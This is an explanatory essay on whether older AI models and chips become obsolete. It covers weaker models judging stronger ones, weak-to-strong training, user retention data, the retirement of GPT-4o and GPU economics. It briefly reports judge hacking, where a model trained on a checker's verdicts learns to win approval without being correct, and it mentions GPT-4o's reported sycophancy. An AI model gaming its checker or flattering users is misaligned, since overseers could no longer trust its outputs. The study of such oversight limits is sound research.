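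The gap in ability at which checking fails depends on the task and the help available to the checker. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged answers by stronger ones. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 had to decide which of its successor's answers to a set of visual puzzles were right. Opus 4.5 solved only 28.8% of the puzzles itself, while the successor, Opus 4.6, solved 60.5%.

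Opus 4.5 was better at judging Opus 4.6's answers when a second copy of Opus 4.6 criticised them than when it heard only from the copy that proposed them. Its score, which gives equal weight to judging correct and incorrect answers, rose by 15.7 points. Most of the gain came from a single criticism, and further argument added almost nothing.

Criticism helped in three of the five pairs of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked less itself when it had a critic. The gap in problem-solving ability between judge and solver did not explain the difference. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles and still benefited when judging a model that solved 62.5%, whereas two judges much closer in ability to their solvers did not benefit. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general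 rule, and they tested only tasks with definite answers.

The older model still has a role in this arrangement, but only with its successor's help. If the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, a user might drop the judge and rely on the critic, unless they trust the judge more.

Checking becomes harder still if developers use the checker's verdicts to train the stronger model. The model can then learn to write answers that the checker accepts more often, without being correct more often. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) compares two explanations of when this happens. It may depend on the gap between the two models, in which case an old checker will become less useful with each generation, or only on the checker's own ability, in which case the checker may remain as useful as before. The main experiments used checkers at least as large as the models in training,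 so they could not show what happens when the checker is weaker.

### Teaching a stronger model

A weaker model can also teach a stronger one, up to a point. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which Burns and colleagues trained a model at about the level of GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2. Some of the answers were wrong, but the student still did better than its teacher and recovered a substantial fraction of the gap between them. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and the student would have scored 90% after training on correct answers, a student scoring 75% would have recovered half of the gap.

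This is possible because the stronger model has already learned a great deal in pre-training. The teacher's answers may be enough to show what the task is, even if many are wrong. But the 2026 paper cites large experiments in which the advantage eventually disappeared as the number of the teacher's answers increased.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that the student often did worse than its weak teachers when the data changed between training and use. A method that learned which of several teachers to rely on did more than 30% better than the alternatives on unfamiliar data. Such changes in data matter for a chain of successors because later machines are likely to take on tasks that earlier ones never faced.

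The size of the gap matters for teaching too. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter model improved more with a teacher of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. A machine's immediate predecessor is therefore likely to teach it better than a much earlier model would, so each generation would tend to replace older ones as teachers as well.

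### Competition for the checking job

An older model that is obsolete for design can still be worth using as a checker, but only if it is a better choice than every other checker the user could run, including small models from the new generation. According to OpenAI's figures, as reported by IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra, the leading model of two months earlier, on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. If the same is true of checking, few users would keep GPT-6 Astra for it.

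An old model might still be the better choice if its users know its weaknesses well, or if they worry that a new checker shares the faults of the new model it checks. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which checking worked particularly well when the checker came from a different model family. But this finding is a reason to use another developer's model, which could be just as new.

The Lean kernel is less likely to become obsolete because it already checks proofs almost perfectly and takes very little computing power to run. A future model could write a faster checker and prove in Lean that the checker follows the same rules, but a user whose proofs the present kernel already checks quickly enough would have little reason to switch.

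## How long older models and chips stay in use

Premise 5 of the obsolescence argument is that a machine is no longer worth using for a task once another machine surpasses it at that task. Costs and availability make this false as stated, but it could still be nearly true if people stopped using each model or chip soon after a better one appeared. Usage records show how long people keep using the older ones.

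These records come from ordinary technological progress, so we can't infer from them how long a machine would stay in use during an intelligence explosion, when successors might arrive every few weeks. They are also only indirect evidence of obsolescence, since people don't always choose as an informed user would.

### Users who stay with an older model

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to more than 300 AI models from over 60 providers. Switching models takes little effort, so if users leave a model as soon as a better one appears, OpenRouter's records should show it. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The data included the time, model and number of tokens for each request, but not what the user had asked or how good the answer was. Most of the analysis covers the 13 months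 to November 2025.

They grouped the users of each model by the month in which they started, and counted how many came back in each later month. Most users of most models soon left. But among people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40% of each group were still using the model in month 5. *The Cinderella “Glass Slipper” Effect* (Aubakirova, 2025), an essay by the lead author, gives slightly different figures of almost 35% for the Gemini group after five months and roughly 40% for the Claude group by month 4. People who started using the same models in the autumn left much faster.

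Aubakirova and colleagues explain this by comparing models to Cinderella's slipper. Some developers have a valuable job that no existing model can do, and they try each new model on it. They stay with the first one that does the job well, because they build their software and routines around it. Most people who adopt that model later are still looking for one that suits them, and soon try another. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never gained a loyal group of users, which the researchers attribute to neither model being the first to solve an important problem.

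The same figures could have other explanations. Changing models may mean rewriting instructions, retesting software and risking new errors, so a developer may stay with a model that no longer does the job best. Others may stay out of habit. Aubakirova and colleagues treat this inertia as a result of a good fit, but users whose model was merely adequate could stay for the same reasons. People who try a model in its first month might also be more committed users in general, but this is less likely because the earliest users of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick left as quickly as everyone else.

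Whether continued use of an old model counts against premise 5 depends on which explanation is right. If nothing had surpassed the old model at a developer's job, the premise does not apply. If something better had appeared but switching was not worthwhile, the premise is false for that developer. If the developer stayed only out of habit, the old model may have been obsolete already. Records that omit the content of the requests are not enough to distinguish these cases.

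Five months is also a short test period. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in mid-November, so for most of the period users of either model could switch to a rival company's model but not to a direct successor. The measure also sets a low bar, since it counts anyone who came back even briefly in a given month as still using the model, even if they had moved most of their work elsewhere.

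Two of the five researchers, including Aubakirova, work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The other three work for OpenRouter. In the essay, Aubakirova advises founders and investors to look for loyal early users as a sign of a successful product. These affiliations and this advice are reasons to be more cautious about the explanation than about the percentages, which are simple counts.

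The OpenRouter data also include GPT-4, a model from March 2023 that newer ones had clearly surpassed. Its users were still paying about $34 per million tokens, roughly 18 times the price of Claude Sonnet 4. Aubakirova and colleagues think customers reserved it for the most demanding tasks. But by 2025 much cheaper models did better at almost everything, so it seems more likely that some customers had not updated old software. If so, they were still using GPT-4 after it had become obsolete for their tasks. Its total usage was small, however, at about 1/2,000 of Claude Sonnet 4's.

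### When a developer withdraws a model

Users can keep using an old model only as long as someone offers it. OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and removed it when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed that decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected.

In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and two versions of GPT-5. By that date GPT-4o had been available for 21 months, apart from the brief interruption, and GPT-5, which OpenAI had introduced to replace it, had been available for six months.

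OpenAI gave three reasons for retiring GPT-4o. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. The company's newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, had become better at what GPT-4o's users missed. And retiring old models would let the company concentrate on the ones most people use. The last reason has little to do with how good the old model is. A developer has to maintain and test every model it offers, and a model with few users may not be worth the effort even if those users prefer it to everything else.

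The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity. APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault*, which reprints a PC Mag article, reports that free ChatGPT users had to move to GPT-5.2. If one user in 20 had been able to choose GPT-4o, 0.1% of all users would have been 2% of those with a choice, still a small minority.

Users objected again before the second retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that they were in revolt, partly because they found the new model's personality cold. They had a reasonable case that nothing had surpassed GPT-4o at conversation, the task they cared about. But critics had called GPT-4o almost sycophantic, and The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes some users as attached to its people-pleasing style. A user who wanted honest advice might have preferred the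 colder successor.

This time OpenAI kept to its decision. It said that the earlier complaints had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth, better help with creative work and a choice of conversational styles. An old model's remaining advantage can be temporary, because the developer learns from complaints about losing it what to add to the next model.

The retirement applied only to ChatGPT, and developers could keep using GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface for the time being. A company whose software depends on a particular model may need months to test a replacement, while a person chatting with ChatGPT can switch immediately. A retirement date therefore marks when one group of users lost access, and others may still be using the model.

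### A cheap new model can take the old one's place

An old model that is good enough for routine work may stay in use because it is cheap, unless a newer model is cheaper. Meta's recent models are a test of this. The table gives each model's score and cost at its highest setting, taken from *Meta*, a comparison by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. The score combines nine evaluations, and the cost is the average per task in those evaluations.

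| Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | 37 | $2.39 | 15.1 minutes |
| Muse Wonder | October | 44 | $6.95 | 18.0 minutes |
| Muse Ember | November | 36 | $0.14 | 4.2 minutes |

Muse Wonder clearly outperforms Muse Ember on this measure, but Ember is still worth using because it costs about a fiftieth as much. A customer can spend $695 on 100 attempts at such tasks with Wonder or almost 5,000 with Ember. According to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model*, Meta intends the two to work together, with Wonder doing the complex planning and Ember the repetitive work. This division of labor fits the principle of comparative advantage. Ember's release directly contradicts premise 5, since Meta released the weaker model after the stronger one and expected customers to want it.

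The older model, Muse Spark 1.3, costs about a third as much as Wonder, so for a month it was the natural choice for work that did not need Wonder. Ember then came within a point of Spark's score at about a seventeenth of the cost and in less than a third of the time. Few users would pay an extra $2.25 per task for that point. Spark might still do better on some users' tasks, because the score is an average, but it has become obsolete for most routine work even though Ember has not surpassed it in quality.

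When Spark 1.3 came out on September 2, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it, at a slightly lower setting, the most cost-efficient model at its level. Ember appeared less than ten weeks later. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* now labels the model deprecated, meaning that Artificial Analysis tests it less often, and suggests considering Muse Wonder. But Spark was still available, and Mint lists it among the Meta models that Google's and Oracle's cloud services offer.

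Mint also reports that Meta trained Ember with the help of Muse Wonder Full, the largest model in the family. A more capable model thus helped produce a cheaper one that took over routine work from an older model.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that, across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price went with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. If that relation held for a model at one-seventeenth of the price, its usage would be only about 15% to 20% higher. But the comparison mixes models of very different quality, so it is a poor guide to what happens when one of two models of nearly equal quality is far cheaper. It is better evidence that many customers will pay for quality, which favors the use of expensive new models over old ones.

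### Better models that the public cannot use

A developer can also keep older models in use by withholding a better one. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, though it wanted eventually to make models of that class safe for general use (Axios, *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). Two months later, Anthropic announced the release of Fable 5, a model of the same class (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

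OpenAI's Astra followed a similar course. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached a critical level of risk. By early September, the company planned a broad release, with the most powerful hacking abilities initially limited to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). For everyone else, an older specialised tool could remain the best available for security work even after Astra's release.

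These delays lasted weeks or months, but future ones may be longer. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some want to keep future leading models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones.

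If the companies stopped releasing their best models, people outside would keep using models that had long been surpassed, though they might have fewer reasons to. Mills describes a proposal for the companies to use their strongest models to build products for fields such as science and mathematics, and to sell those products without giving customers the models themselves. A laboratory that could buy a finished analysis this way might no longer need an older model for that work. If the companies instead stopped training, today's strongest internal models would be the last in their chain unless someone else continued it.

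Even staff with access to a better model don't always abandon the older one. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes Model 2 as noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many of Anthropic's internal tasks. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it. In August, the company was using both models heavily for coding, work by agents and generating data. Axios doesn't say which model did which work, but the better one had evidently not replaced the other throughout the company.

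### When to switch off an old chip

Most AI models run on graphics processing units, or GPUs. An owner deciding whether to keep an old GPU should ignore what it cost, because that money is already spent. The chip is worth switching off if it earns less than it costs to run, or if a newer chip would make better use of the same power and space, even after counting the newer chip's price.

A hypothetical data centre has 1,000 kilowatts of power. An old chip needs 1 kilowatt, including cooling, and rents for $1.20 an hour. Electricity and maintenance cost $0.20 an hour, which leaves $1.00. A new chip needs 2 kilowatts and rents for $5.00 an hour. Running it costs $0.40 an hour, and its purchase price, spread over its working life, adds $2.00. That leaves $2.60 an hour, or $1.30 per kilowatt.

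The owner makes $1,000 an hour if old chips use all the power and $1,300 if new chips do. The owner should therefore replace the old chips, even though every one of them is profitable. The table shows how the decision changes with the circumstances.

| Circumstances | Old chip's profit per kilowatt | New chip's profit per kilowatt | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spare power | $1.00 | $1.30 | Replace old chips |
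| Plenty of spare power | $1.00 | $1.30 | Keep old chips and add new ones |
| No spare power, and new chips cost $3.00 an hour to buy | $1.00 | $0.80 | Keep old chips |
| No spare power, and all rents double | $2.20 | $3.80 | Replace old chips |
| Plenty of spare power, but an old chip rents for only $0.15 | −$0.05 | $1.30 | Switch old chips off |

Let r be the old chip's revenue per hour, c its running cost per hour and p the power it needs. Let R, C and P be the same quantities for the new chip, and K its purchase cost per hour. The owner should retire the old chip if r is less than c. If power is the limit, the owner should also replace it if (r − c)/p is less than (R − C − K)/P. In the example, old chips stay in use as long as K is more than $2.60.

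Old chips stay in use longest when new ones are expensive or unavailable, or when there is spare power. High rents do not necessarily keep old chips in use. If all rents double, an old chip earns more, but replacing it becomes even more profitable.

The example leaves out the cost of changing the equipment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *The Second Contract* that owners rarely dismantle or move a rack of chips once it is in place. When the first rental contract ends, the owner may have to choose between renting the rack out again and leaving it unused, so even a low price can be worth accepting. Loan agreements may also help keep old chips in data centres by restricting their sale. Those of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, prohibit it from selling its GPU servers in the ordinary course of business.

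### How long chips last

Chips rarely go out of use because they wear out. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) reports that a research computing centre physically replaced only six cards among 448 A100s observed for about two and a half years and 608 H100s observed for about five months. The annual replacement rate was 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. If the higher rate stayed constant, about 95% of H100s would still work after six years, but the H100 data cover too short a period to show whether failures increase with age.

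Cloud companies nevertheless retire working chips. Google Cloud closed its last service using Nvidia's P100 in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 at eight years, and both companies had stopped offering the K80 at about seven. The loss of software support contributes to this. In August 2025 Nvidia released a version of CUDA, the software for programming its chips, that no longer supported the V100's generation.

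These ages run from the launch of each design, but cloud providers keep buying a chip for years after its launch, so some of the P100s that Google retired may have worked for much less than nine years. Contracts for particular chips are better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029. It attributes their continued profitability to limits on power and to older infrastructure. New chips are less likely to replace an A100 if the building that holds it cannot power or cool them.

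Company accounts usually assume a shorter life. A company spreads the cost of its chips over the years it expects to use them, which accountants call depreciation. Zeoli gives six years as the usual period and says sceptics argue for three. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, reports that in January 2025 Meta adopted 5.5 years for most of its servers and network equipment, while Amazon did the opposite.

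An accounting life is a forecast that affects profits. If a company spreads a $15 billion equipment cost over 5.5 years, it deducts about $2.7 billion from its profits each year, compared with $3.75 billion over four years. Meta's change added $2.59 billion to its 2025 net income. Its managers may sincerely expect to use the equipment for that long, but a longer forecast also makes the company look more profitable. CoreWeave's lenders have the opposite incentive, since they could lose money if the chips lost their value too soon. According to Cape Fear Advisors, they also agreed to a six-year schedule, which assumes the chips will be worth nothing at the end.

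### What rental prices show

Rents for older chips rose in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives figures that Andreessen Horowitz published from the data provider Ornn. Since January, rents had risen by 35% for the H100, 160% for the newer H200 and 120% for the still newer B200. Even the six-year-old A100 rented for slightly more than in January. In October Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier because computing power was still scarce. Feeley quotes him as expecting to use such chips even after the company has written off their full cost.

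An old chip's rent can rise even as it falls relative to the rent of newer chips. If the H100's rent rose by 35% and that of its successor, the B200, rose by 120%, the H100's rent fell by almost 40% relative to the B200's. In the data centre example, such a change would make replacing the old chips more attractive, if the owner could still buy new ones at the old price.

TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200* reports an estimate by the research firm Silicon Data that B200s were reselling for 158% of their launch price in September 2026. It adds that startups, which could once rent computing power with a one-year commitment, increasingly had to commit to three years and pay 30% to 40% in advance. When new chips are this expensive, older ones can still be worth running, as in the row of the table where buying a new chip costs $3.00 an hour.

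Andreessen Horowitz also compared rents with a schedule in which a chip loses the same amount of value each year and is worth nothing after six. Every chip it tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than this schedule implied, but rents above the schedule can still be far below the original price. For example, a chip that rented for $6 when new would rent for $2 after four years on the schedule. At 50% above the schedule, it would rent for $3, half the original price.

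Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the GPU cycle, once thought to be four years, is probably eight or more. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reports that Huang, Elon Musk and the investor Gavin Baker all believe GPUs no longer lose value as they used to. Musk argues that better software and models get more useful work from each watt, so even an old chip becomes more valuable. If he is right, new models can make older models obsolete while keeping older chips in use.

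The argument is plausible, but better models also increase what new chips can produce, so they raise the value of old chips only while customers want more computing power than new chips can supply. If chipmakers caught up with demand, rents could fall until many old chips no longer earned enough to cover their electricity, and the prices reported for 2026 don't rule this out. The people making the argument also gain from it, since Nvidia sells GPUs, Musk's company SpaceX rents out computing power, and Baker invests in the industry.

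The two sides may also be measuring different things. Zeoli argues that chips physically last longer than either side assumes but earn most of their money early. A chip could then run for nine years, as its defenders say, while its owner has to recover most of the cost in the first few, as the sceptics worry. For premise 5, how long a chip is used matters more than when it pays for itself. An owner will keep a chip that earns very little if no better chip could use its space.

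Newer chips can also make old ones less important without replacing any of them. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. If every chip sold before that year was still running, those older chips supplied about 22% of the total by mid-2026. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, but three years of growth at that pace would reduce their share to about 1%, even if they all kept running.
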